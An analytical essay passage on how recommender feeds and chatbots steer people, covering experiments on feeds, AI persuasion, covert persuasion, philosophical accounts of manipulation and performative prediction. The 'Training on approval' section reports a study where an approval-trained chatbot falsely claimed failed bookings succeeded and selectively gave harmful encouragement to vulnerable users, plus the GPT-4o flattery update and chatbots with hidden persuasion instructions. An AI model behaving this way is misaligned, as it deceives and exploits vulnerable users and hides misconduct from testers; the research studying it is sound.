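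Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos and, because it rarely showed them any, had little data to correct the estimate. When the campaign boosted these videos, people watched them and the system learned from their responses. Afterwards it recommended more games, anime and sport and fewer videos about books and current affairs.

The pattern of these changes supports that explanation. The categories that gained most were generally those that fans of celebrity videos had already been seeing. If the reminders had merely amused people, the effect should have faded soon after the videos disappeared.

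The experiment randomised the boost but not the system's later learning, so it can't isolate the effect of that learning. The feed changed only slightly on average. Games gained most, rising from 3.92 to about 4.07 per cent of recommended videos, although the change must have been larger for the minority who saw a reminder. People became more likely to play what the feed offered in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better matching, but the people themselves might have changed.

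They describe the outcome as a better match between users and content. The match did improve by the platform's usual measures, but the campaign was meant to reduce viewing at three in the morning. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer visits don't necessarily leave people better off.

### Feeds and political attitudes

During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some Facebook and Instagram users. The political content in their feeds changed substantially and they used the platforms less, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. Related experiments at Meta that removed reshared posts, or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, also found no effect on attitudes.

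Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) argue in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that switching an algorithm off may come too late to reveal its effects. In summer 2023, they paid American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, and 4,965 people completed the study. Some people in each group had previously used the other feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

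Switching it on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they became 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching it off had no comparable effect. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each party.

The accounts people followed help to explain the difference. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists, and people who switched to it began to follow conservative activists. People who left the ranked feed kept following the same accounts. In a small subsample at the end of the study, posts from conservative accounts were about 60 per cent more common in the chronological feeds of people who had been moved to the ranked feed than in those of people who had stayed on the chronological one.

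This affects Ruth's control over her own feed, because if she turns ranking off, she will still see the accounts it led her to follow. Following them will look like her own choice, and in one sense it was, since she pressed the follow button.

The effects of switching the ranked feed on and switching it off aren't fully comparable. About three-quarters of the participants started on the ranked feed, which was the default. The rest had chosen the chronological feed, and they may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how much they like to be in control. The results also cover only one platform during one summer, and Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the effect.

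A larger experiment tested feeds designed to reduce hostility between the parties. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter Facebook, X and Reddit feeds for 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. Each person saw either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. One replaced political posts with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable, and another added news from credible outlets.

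Taken together, the alternative feeds reduced hostility towards the other party by about 0.03 standard deviations. On a 100-degree scale, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. That is small, but the gap has grown by only about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades. The alternative feeds had no detectable effect on people's well-being, their knowledge of the news or their support for political violence. People spent slightly more time on X, slightly less on Facebook and Reddit, and reported slightly worse experiences.

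The extension worked only on desktop computers, so it didn't change the feeds on people's phones. The effect might also be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed. Even so, the experiments on political feeds have found effects of at most about a tenth of a standard deviation, and often none.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

One conversation with a chatbot can move people's stated views much further. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, a persuasive conversation moved people's ratings 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side, compared with the ratings of people who had no such conversation.

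The study compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply by predicted belief change (open models) | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply by predicted belief change (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
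| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Hackenburg and colleagues tested a very direct form of predictive optimisation, choosing a chatbot's replies by how far they were predicted to move a person's opinion. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to make these predictions. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of a small chatbot model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model.

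Personalisation added surprisingly little, given how much people worry about it. One reason may be that models are poor at predicting how a person differs from others even when they have a lot of information about her, as the tests of digital twins found. But the chatbots in this study had only the person's initial opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and political party. A chatbot that had talked to Ruth every night for a year would have much more information about her, and the experiment can't show how much more persuasive that would make it.

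The most persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62 per cent of its checkable claims were accurate, against 78 per cent with other instructions. Persuasiveness was correlated with the number of claims, and models seem to make more errors when they make more claims. The falsehoods themselves probably didn't add to the persuasion, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

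*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when it compared newer models with people. The human persuaders included four world debating champions, who had researched the issues in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The models beat elite debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, written at human speed, which reduced its checkable claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation.

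Whether the people being persuaded felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how much of what it said was false. A chatbot that gives Ruth twenty reasons to sleep earlier may therefore persuade her partly with false ones, and she probably wouldn't notice.

Much of this attitude change wears off. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. In the expert study, the effect of the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

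### From opinions to signatures

People often agree with a cause but do nothing about it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to another website and entering a name and email address. Persuasion raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. It also made people more likely to let the organisation behind the petition keep a donation instead of switching it to another charity.

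The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Telling the model to argue from information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. Across conditions, the researchers found no correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing, but they could easily have missed a moderate one because they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other.

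A further result suggests why the chatbots' effects on opinions and on signing might differ. The chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but they raised signing mostly among people who did. Much of the effect on signing therefore came from getting people to act on a view they already held. A sleep coach does something similar when it gets Ruth to bed at ten on a night when she already wants to go, as does a betting company's chatbot when it talks to Daniel on a night when he is already tempted to bet.

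The study with expert persuaders also tested donations, using canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. The AI increased the average donation from a £1 bonus by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence, though the canvassers had to work by text message. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another chance to donate and detected no difference, so the earlier conversation had apparently not made people more generous in a lasting way.

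### Eight weeks of covert argument

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a subject with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds, whereas ordinary users can talk about something else.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service with the usual features and gave 3,160 Americans four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbots had hidden instructions to argue against their user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation gave a natural opening. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them also had one conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

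Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument would shift the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation would shift it by 21.

The main reason for the difference is probably how many people saw the argument and how much of it they saw. Velez and colleagues had chosen a subject that touches on work and money, but the chatbot raised it in only 3.4 per cent of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had never encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40 per cent still never encountered it.

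However, the people who never met the argument account for only about a tenth of the gap. The instructions increased the share of people who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those additional people, it would average about 0.068 standard deviations among them, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

The people who did encounter the argument saw much less of it, with the sentences that mentioned basic income totalling 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. They also had longer to forget it, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. Among people who had an opening for the argument within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those it reached was 0.14. That figure is only suggestive, because Velez and colleagues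 picked out this group after the experiment and its members weren't chosen at random.

One result doesn't fit the idea that each additional covert argument shifts attitudes a little further. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for covert arguments met more than twice as many as those with the fewest (an average of 1.9 conversations containing them, compared with 0.8), but their attitudes moved no further. Perhaps a passing remark has very little effect however often it comes up, but neither group had many of these conversations.

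A side experiment supports the exposure explanation. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. This shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Covert persuasion can evidently work when it concerns the subject people came to discuss.

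The results are therefore more worrying for some subjects than for others. Elections and voting made up about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in one week of September 2026, which leaves a company few chances to influence votes. Ruth opens her sleep coach to talk about going to bed, so that limit doesn't apply to it. If she keeps using it, the experiments with open conversations are probably the better guide to what it could do.

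People also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased when it covertly tried to persuade them, and were a little less willing to go on using it, although they didn't use it any less during the study. A company could give bolder instructions than Velez and colleagues did, or train a model specially to persuade, which they didn't do. Either might persuade people more, but would probably also make the attempt easier to notice.

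### Training on approval

Chatbots may also learn to influence people without being told to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model to win approval from simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated each conversation with the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers retrained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

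The chatbot had safety training and mostly behaved well at first, but within a few rounds it had learned to do harmful things that earned approval. When a booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, it said the booking had gone through. It also encouraged drug use when a user was tempted and wanted encouragement.

The researchers then changed the therapy-like conversations so that only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. Background information about these users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to identify them and give them harmful encouragement, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

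Simple arithmetic shows why so small a group can be enough. If the model can tell the two kinds of user apart, its average approval is

*0.98 × (approval from ordinary users) + 0.02 × (approval from vulnerable users)*

It can raise the second term without lowering the first. The size of the group affects how quickly training finds the harmful strategy, but not whether that strategy scores better. The behaviour is also hard to detect, because a tester who tried fifty random users would expect only one of them to be vulnerable.

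Attempts to stop the chatbot from manipulating users worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety training improved its scores on safety tests more than it reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped more, but sometimes led the chatbot to learn subtler manipulation.

The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the study can't show how many real people would reward such replies. Its model is also small and old by present standards. But the study does show that a model trained on approval can learn to find and exploit a small group of vulnerable people without anyone intending it.

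A milder case involved real users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which, combined with other changes, weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The company's trials with users had gone well, although some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The update flattered users in general rather than singling out vulnerable ones, so it confirms only part of what Williams and colleagues found. But it does show that a reply can please people in the moment even if the company and many of its users don't want replies like it.

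In their experiment on covert persuasion, Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot the same opening messages with instructions to persuade covertly and with instructions to persuade openly. They scored the replies with a model that predicts which reply users would prefer, and the covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. If a company also trained a persuasive chatbot on users' approval, the training might therefore push it towards persuasion that people are less likely to notice. This is a guess, because the researchers did not train a model this way.

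### Whether people come to want different things

Small average effects don't rule out large effects on a few people. An average shift of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved by that much, or that 2 per cent of people moved by 1.7 standard deviations and nobody else moved. Velez and colleagues found no group that moved nearly that far, but such a group would be hard to detect in an experiment with a few thousand participants unless the researchers already knew whom to look for.

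Most of the experiments also change the system only for individuals and leave the world around them as it was. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, people who make videos would make different ones, and Ruth's friends would see and share different things. Stray and colleagues expect their feeds would have larger effects in that case. Some computer scientists call a platform's power to change behaviour "performative power", and experiments on individuals mostly don't measure this part of it.

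Lasting preferences are harder still to study, because a change in what people watch doesn't necessarily mean they want different things. When a platform changes the items *x* a person sees, her responses will change even if her own state *θ* stays the same. To show that *θ* has changed, researchers would have to stop the treatment, wait, and offer both groups the same items. The Chinese sleep experiment followed people for eight weeks, but the two groups' feeds differed throughout.

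The Netflix model comes closer to the question, because it updates its estimate of a viewer's tastes after everything she watches. If Ruth watches a sports film and the model then predicts that she will enjoy sports documentaries, the film may have given her a new interest or revealed an old one. Zielnicki and colleagues say they are more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating these two explanations. The difference hardly matters for predicting what Ruth will watch next, but judging whether the system has changed her depends heavily on it.

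In the persuasion studies, all participants answered the same questions months later, and most of the effect had gone. But the questions were about policies and donations, and the participants had had only a single conversation. Nobody has followed people through years of daily use and then asked how they want to spend their evenings.

Effects can also grow over time as well as fade, so we can't simply extend the short-run results. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of evidence from industry, describes an experiment in which the music service Pandora varied how many advertisements people heard. The effects could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. When YouTube made its recommendations more varied, the number of people who watched every day rose, and the effect grew over more than four months. These are effects on habits of use, and effects on opinions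 about a policy may develop quite differently.

The hardest problem is finding a comparison group that hasn't used ranked feeds. Almost everyone in these experiments has used them for years, so the studies measure the effect of a few more weeks with or without them. That can be misleading, as it was on X, where switching the algorithm off made it look harmless. Simulations can cover years of use, but the researcher has to decide in advance how the simulated people's preferences will change. A proper test would have to begin before people first used a ranked feed, which for many would now mean in childhood.

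## When steering is manipulation or another wrong to autonomy

Influence can be effective without being wrong. Ruth's teachers, friends and doctor have all changed what she does and wants, and she is mostly better off for it. So evidence that chatbots and feeds change people doesn't settle whether they wrong anyone. Philosophers have usually approached that question by asking what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* points out that people typically distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, which leaves open whether everything in between is manipulation and whether manipulation is always immoral.

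Three cases make the rival answers easier to compare.

A video feed trained only to raise clicks on adverts learns to advertise a dating subscription to Ruth late at night, when her scrolling resembles that of people who went on to subscribe. She is lonely at those times, but nobody at the company knows that, and nobody told the software to look for loneliness.

A sleep coach tells Ruth that it will try to persuade her to go to bed at ten, then gives her true, relevant arguments.

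Tom wants to walk more. After every walk, his health app tells him that he is one of its most determined walkers. The app sends everyone the same message. Tom walks a little further each week.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. They contrast it with persuasion and coercion, using the example of a car dealership manager who wants her staff to work late. She persuades them if she argues that summer shoppers buy in the evening or offers overtime pay, and she coerces them if she threatens to sack them. In each case the staff know what is influencing them and can take it into account, whereas a manipulator influences people without their knowledge.

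Suppose a man loves martinis but shouldn't drink. If his friends openly put fine martinis in front of him, they tempt him, but Susser and colleagues say they don't manipulate him, because he can see what they are doing. Other friends, knowing he worries about his weight, quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will come across them, and he decides not to drink. These friends have manipulated him, even though he agrees he is better off sober.

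An influence can count as open even if people don't know exactly how it works. Smokers who see a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet understand roughly that health officials want to put them off. If the alcohol lobby had in fact paid for the pictures to drive smokers to drink, the influence would have been hidden. Likewise, Ruth needn't understand the ranking formula, but she should not be badly wrong about why something is on her screen.

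Susser and colleagues add that someone must intend to hide the influence. Their definition doesn't require exploiting a weakness or targeting an individual, but both make manipulation more effective and more worrying. They apply the definition to Uber, which queued up a driver's next ride before the current one ended. Drivers may have felt pressed, but they could see what was happening, so this was not obviously manipulation. By the same reasoning, the autoplay on Ruth's video app is not obviously manipulation either, though it may be wrong for other reasons.

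### Leading someone astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulation by the influencer's aim, which is to make someone fall short of an ideal for her beliefs, desires or emotions. On his account, beliefs should be true and relevant to the matter at hand. Desires should fit what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

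In one of his examples, Jill is afraid of losing her job, and she and Jack are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack mentions the possible lay-offs to make her anxious so she will give in. He says nothing false, but he makes an irrelevant fact prominent in her mind. By contrast, somebody who describes starving children vividly so that a listener will feel as sad as the facts warrant also appeals to emotion, but isn't manipulating anyone.

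Noggle judges whether influence is manipulative by what the influencer thinks is ideal for the other person, just as a liar is someone who says what he himself believes is false. On this view, a sincere racist who stirs up fear isn't a manipulator, since he thinks the fear is appropriate. Noggle accepts this and says we should condemn him for his racism instead. Noggle's more recent *Manipulation* defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. That definition may cover influences that nobody planned.

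### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation can happen openly. He borrows the case of a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She sees exactly what he is doing but still feels guilty and cancels the trip. His own example is Zaire, an expert in online marketing who has no plans for children. As she approaches thirty, she starts to see adverts for baby products. She knows exactly why they appear, but they still make her doubt her decision.

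Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden, it ceases to be manipulation once the victim notices. Victims could then seem partly to blame for failing to notice, and governments might educate the public instead of restraining the manipulators. This objection has less force against Susser and colleagues than he suggests, because they recommend judging a practice by whether the influencer tries to hide it, even if the attempt fails. Zaire is a harder case for them, because they would have to say that she has simply given in to bad reasons.

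On Klenk's own account, manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether his method will show her any reasons there are for it. We can test this by asking whether he would have used the method even if it had shown her no reasons. Klenk's example is reminders from the meditation app Headspace. Designers are manipulating users if they send the reminders to raise engagement without caring whether they show why a moment of calm would help, but not if showing this is their purpose.

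### Nudges that adapt to the person

A nudge leaves every option open. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) gives the example of an employer who enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. More staff end up with a pension, although anyone can leave. Some countries similarly treat everyone as an organ donor by default.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges with the economist Richard Thaler, defends them partly by arguing that they are unavoidable. The pension form must have a default unless the employer makes everyone answer, which is also a burden. Koralus replies that presentation makes little difference to many choices. He also denies that an arrangement nobody designed should count as a nudge, just as the layout of an unplanned old town doesn't show that urban planning is inevitable.

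Susser and colleagues think most of the nudges Thaler and Sunstein recommend are harmless, because they are open and help people overcome their weaknesses. A nudge becomes manipulative when it is hidden and exploits a weakness. Nutrition labels are clearly not manipulative, but Susser and colleagues are less sure about Minnesota's practice of telling residents that 90 per cent of them pay their taxes, since the statement was true but its purpose may have been hidden.

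Karen Yeung, another legal scholar, coined the word "hypernudge" in 2017 for doing this with software and large amounts of data. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level arranges one shelf for everybody, but a platform can arrange a different shelf for each customer, record what she takes, and rearrange it before she looks again. As Susser and colleagues explain, Yeung emphasises that platforms also adjust each person's options using patterns across the whole population. The platform may therefore find weaknesses Ruth doesn't know she has, because thousands of people who scroll as she does have already revealed them.

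Continuous adjustment can turn an acceptable nudge into manipulation even if its wording stays the same. Uber used to tell drivers who were logging off that they were, say, $10 short of earning $330. Susser and colleagues don't count this as manipulation, because it was open and barely targeted. They would worry if the company secretly set each driver's goals according to when their bills were due.

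Sunstein's argument from inevitability is also weaker here. Something has to come first on Ruth's screen, but a company doesn't have to choose it based on what has worked on her when she was tired.

### Software without intentions

Most of these tests require someone to have an intention, and in the case of the lonely advert perhaps nobody does. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, considers three possible holders of the intention. It might belong to the company, but philosophers dispute whether companies have intentions beyond those of their members, and official statements are poor evidence of them. For example, Google has advised app makers to "consider multiple monetization models", which shows that it wants them to make money but not how it wants them to do so. The intention might belong to an employee, but a company can cause harm that no single employee foresaw. Or it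 might belong to the algorithm, but that claim is too controversial to support an accusation.

Pepp and colleagues (2022) therefore drop the requirement of intention. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes the resulting difficulty, which is that somebody can accidentally fill a man with a desire to get drunk and relive an old romance, bypassing his reasoning completely, without manipulating him. To exclude such accidents, Pepp and colleagues add a condition, which Graff quotes, that an influence is manipulation only if the behaviour that produces it occurs partly because it tends to have that effect. An advert that appears at eleven at night because people click on it at that hour meets the condition.

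Graff thinks this is the right direction but objects that usually nobody can explain why a deep neural network produced a particular output. This objection seems to me only partly right, and the part that matters is narrow.

We know the advert's timing comes from a feed the company trained to raise clicks, but we may not know whether that timing works because Ruth is lonely then or because she finally has a moment to read. Only the first explanation would make the timing manipulative.

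### Alice and the concert ticket

Graff proposes to judge influence by the danger it creates. On this view, steering is wrong when it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it, unless something outweighs the wrong. Such steering is a kind of negligence. A housing company whose building collapses on its tenants has wronged them whatever it intended, and an employer who exposes workers to asbestos has wronged even those who never fall ill.

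His example is Alice, who opens a social media site one evening and sees one photo after another of her friends at parties. She begins to feel dissatisfied with her own quiet evenings. She then sees an advert for concert tickets, clicks on it, finds a band she vaguely likes, invites her friend Brandon and buys two tickets. The site's algorithm had learned that people like Alice click on such adverts after seeing such photos, especially in the evening.

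Suppose instead that Brandon happens to message Alice at that moment to suggest the concert. She is just as unsettled and may decide just as badly, but Brandon has done nothing wrong, because he did not know what state she was in.

According to Graff, the algorithm could damage Alice's autonomy in two ways. Autonomy requires that she can act for reasons that really count in favour of what she does. False news and adverts that play on irrational fears give her things that only look like reasons, and heavy use might weaken the attention and memory she needs to tell the difference. Autonomy also requires that her choices fit her wider commitments. Alice had decided to spend her free evenings learning French. A concert may be a good way to spend an evening, but she chose it because of a passing mood and may later feel that the decision wasn't really hers.

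The second condition explains why telling users the reason for an advert isn't always enough. If the site told Alice that her activity suggested an interest in livelier evenings, and she agreed on reflection, she would be responding to a reason, but she might still never learn French. One missed evening hardly matters, but an algorithm that has identified her weak moment will target it whenever she logs in, and in time she may stop thinking of herself as someone who learns languages.

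The company doesn't know about the French, but Graff answers that it doesn't need to, because it can foresee that software that detects moods precisely and exploits them whenever this raises clicks will often pull people away from their commitments.

This is the most useful of the accounts for judging companies whose software nobody fully understands, but the comparison with asbestos makes the evidence for it seem stronger than it is. Researchers know that asbestos is dangerous because they have studied people exposed to it. Graff offers his examples as illustrations, leaves a fuller review of the evidence to later work, and concedes that findings on social media and self-esteem are inconclusive. Hardly anyone has measured whether feeds draw people away from their commitments, so the size of the risk is partly a guess.

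### Where the tests disagree

Applied to the three cases, the tests give these results:

| Test | Lonely advert | Open sleep coach | Flattering health app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionally hidden influence | Not if the feed learned it unprompted | No | Yes, if the developer means Tom to take the praise as genuine |
| Intent to lead astray | Not if nobody intended it | No | Yes, if the developer thinks the praise is false |
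| Carelessness about reasons | Yes | Depends on why the developer chose arguments | Yes |
| Influence that occurs because of its effect | Probably | Probably not | Probably |
| Avoidable risk to autonomy | Wrong | Usually acceptable | Probably acceptable |

Susser and colleagues call a practice much like the lonely advert manipulative "beyond any doubt". They had in mind a leaked Facebook document, reported in 2017, about detecting when users as young as fourteen felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target adverts. Their definition requires the influence to be intended, so it would cover a company that adopted such a strategy deliberately but not a feed that learned it from clicks, even though Ruth would see the same advert at the same moment. This is an awkward distinction, since a company could avoid meeting the definition by never looking into what its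 software had learned.

The advert is manipulative by Klenk's test because the company wants a click and doesn't care whether Ruth has a reason to give it one. But the honest sleep coach can also count as manipulative by the same test. Suppose the developer chose replies by how much they were predicted to change people's minds, and accurate arguments happened to score highest. The developer would have used guilt or jokes if those had worked better. Ruth would then be manipulated by true and relevant arguments, which is hard to believe about tonight's conversation. It is a reasonable concern about next month's, though, because retraining could replace the arguments with anything that worked better. The condition from Pepp and colleagues doesn't have this result, because it is only necessary for manipulation. The coach's replies do occur because they persuade, but giving Ruth good reasons doesn't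 bypass her judgement.

The accounts divide differently over Tom's app. If he hears the praise as he would a crowd cheering at a fun run, nothing is hidden from him. If he thinks the app has compared him with other walkers, it has misled him, and the calorie articles show that a hidden influence can be manipulation even when its purpose is good. Noggle's 1996 account gives a similar answer, since the developer is trying to make Tom believe something false, even though Tom's desire to walk moves in the right direction. For Graff, the main consideration is that the app helps Tom keep to his own project of walking.

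Graff's account seems too lenient here. A well-meant lie can wrong Tom slightly without endangering his autonomy, and the developer could easily avoid lying by telling him that he walked two kilometres further than last week.

### Ordinary advertising and friendship

If carelessness about reasons is enough for manipulation, much selling is manipulative. Klenk accepts this but denies that manipulation is always wrong. He thinks parents may often manipulate small children, for example. His view therefore avoids condemning ordinary advertising in general, but it also means that we can't decide whether to object to an advert just by knowing that it is manipulative.

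Noggle would excuse an advertiser who sincerely believed in the picture he was selling, though he doubts many do. Graff can distinguish most billboards from an advert timed to reach someone who is lonely without considering the advertiser's sincerity, because a billboard shows the same picture to everyone who passes and can't be timed to appear when one of them is miserable.

Friendship is less of a problem than it first appears, even though friends tease, coax and cheer each other up, and little of this is rational argument. The philosopher Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of steering other people too much or towards the wrong ends, and thinks there is an opposite vice of influencing them too little. On that view, a friend who never tried to talk Ruth out of anything would also be failing her. Noggle goes further and suggests that giving up manipulation is a precondition of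 genuine friendship. A decent friend is also selective in a way that a feed trained on clicks is not. According to Graff, such a friend plays on someone's mood only for the sake of reasons that the friend thinks are especially important.

The hidden-influence test is the strictest for friends, since under it the people who posted the calorie articles acted wrongly. That verdict may be right, because they would have done something that needed forgiving, even though the man would probably forgive them.

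### The contented user

Suppose that Ruth takes out the dating subscription, meets somebody and is delighted. Susser and colleagues argue that she may still have been wronged, because manipulation interferes with how a person decides, even if she would have decided the same way without it. They quote T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own flat, even though a decorator might do it better, so that it reflects his own taste.

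*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong. Manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. It also replaces people's choices about their own lives with the choices of outsiders, who probably know less about those lives. In Ruth's case, the happy outcome weakens the second reason but not the first. Graff's comparison with asbestos also supports the view that a wrong remains, because exposing someone to a risk is wrong even if they escape harm.

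Still, contentment matters if it lasts once the person understands the influence. If the company told Ruth that it had timed the advert for her loneliest hour, she might feel used, or she might not mind and ask it to continue. Tom might well want to keep the praise after learning that everyone gets it. Someone who understands an influence and asks for more has given permission, and the objection that it was hidden from them no longer applies. That permission covers only later influence, and it carries less weight if the system has also shaped what the person is content with.

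## Predictions that change the behaviour they predict

When an app promotes the clips it predicts Ruth will watch, she watches them partly because the app promoted them, and the company records the prediction as a success. Computer scientists call a prediction performative when using it changes the outcome it predicts.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) gave this idea its mathematical form in *Performative Prediction*. In their opening example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Predictions can also be self-defeating. In a survey of the field, also titled *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the example of a traffic service that reports a quiet road, which becomes busy as drivers switch to it. They treat recommendations as potentially self-fulfilling, since people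 are more likely to watch a video that a platform displays prominently.

### Omar and true crime

Machine learning normally assumes that a model does not affect the data it will be used on. Perdomo and colleagues drop that assumption. They write *θ* for the model's settings (earlier formulas used *θ* for the person's state) and *D(θ)* for the distribution of data that people produce once the company uses a model with those settings. If the company changes the settings, people may behave differently, which would change *D(θ)*.

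Suppose Omar picks one video each evening, either from genre A, true crime, or from genre B, comedy. The model has a single setting *θ*, which is the predicted chance that he picks A. The app also uses *θ* to decide how strongly to promote A. Omar's actual chance of picking A is

*p(θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ*

With no promotion he picks true crime on 30 per cent of evenings, and with full promotion on 90 per cent.

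The company first watches Omar without promoting anything, and sets *θ* to 0.30. This estimate is correct when the company makes it, but the app then promotes true crime a little, and Omar picks it 48 per cent of the time. The company retrains on the new records and sets *θ* to 0.48, which raises his rate to 58.8 per cent. The next round raises it to 65.3 per cent. The rate keeps rising in smaller and smaller steps towards 75 per cent, where retraining would no longer change it, because 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 is 0.75.

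The model is now perfectly calibrated. It predicts that Omar will pick true crime on three evenings in four, and he does. The current records don't distinguish him from somebody who has always liked true crime that much, although left alone he would pick it on fewer than one evening in three. Ruth's habit of choosing cooking on nine evenings in ten may also be a result of promotion, since Omar would have an equally strong habit under full promotion.

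### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk of a model as its expected loss on the data that its own use produces:

*PR(θ) = E[loss(z; θ)], where z is drawn from D(θ)*

A model is performatively stable if no other settings would have a lower loss on the data it produces, holding those data fixed. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that model would itself produce. Retraining can stop at a stable model, as it does at 0.75 for Omar, but finding an optimal one means comparing how people would behave under every possible setting.

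Take squared error as the loss. If Omar picks A with probability *p* and the model predicts *θ*, the expected squared error is *p(1 − p) + (p − θ)²*. The first part comes from Omar's own variability, which no forecast can remove, and the second from the forecast being wrong. Putting in *p = 0.3 + 0.6θ* and simplifying gives

*PR(θ) = 0.3 − 0.2θ²*

| Setting *θ* | Omar picks A | Error from his variability | Error from a wrong forecast | Total |
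|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.2100 | 0.0900 | 0.3000 |
| 0.30 | 48% | 0.2496 | 0.0324 | 0.2820 |
| 0.75 (stable) | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 1 (optimal) | 90% | 0.0900 | 0.0100 | 0.1000 |

An optimiser that accounts for its own effect would therefore set *θ* to 1. It would then predict that Omar always picks true crime, which is slightly wrong because he does so 90 per cent of the time. The total error is still much lower than at the stable point, because Omar's choices have become much more regular. Ordinary retraining would move the setting from 1 to 0.90, then 0.84, and eventually back to 0.75.

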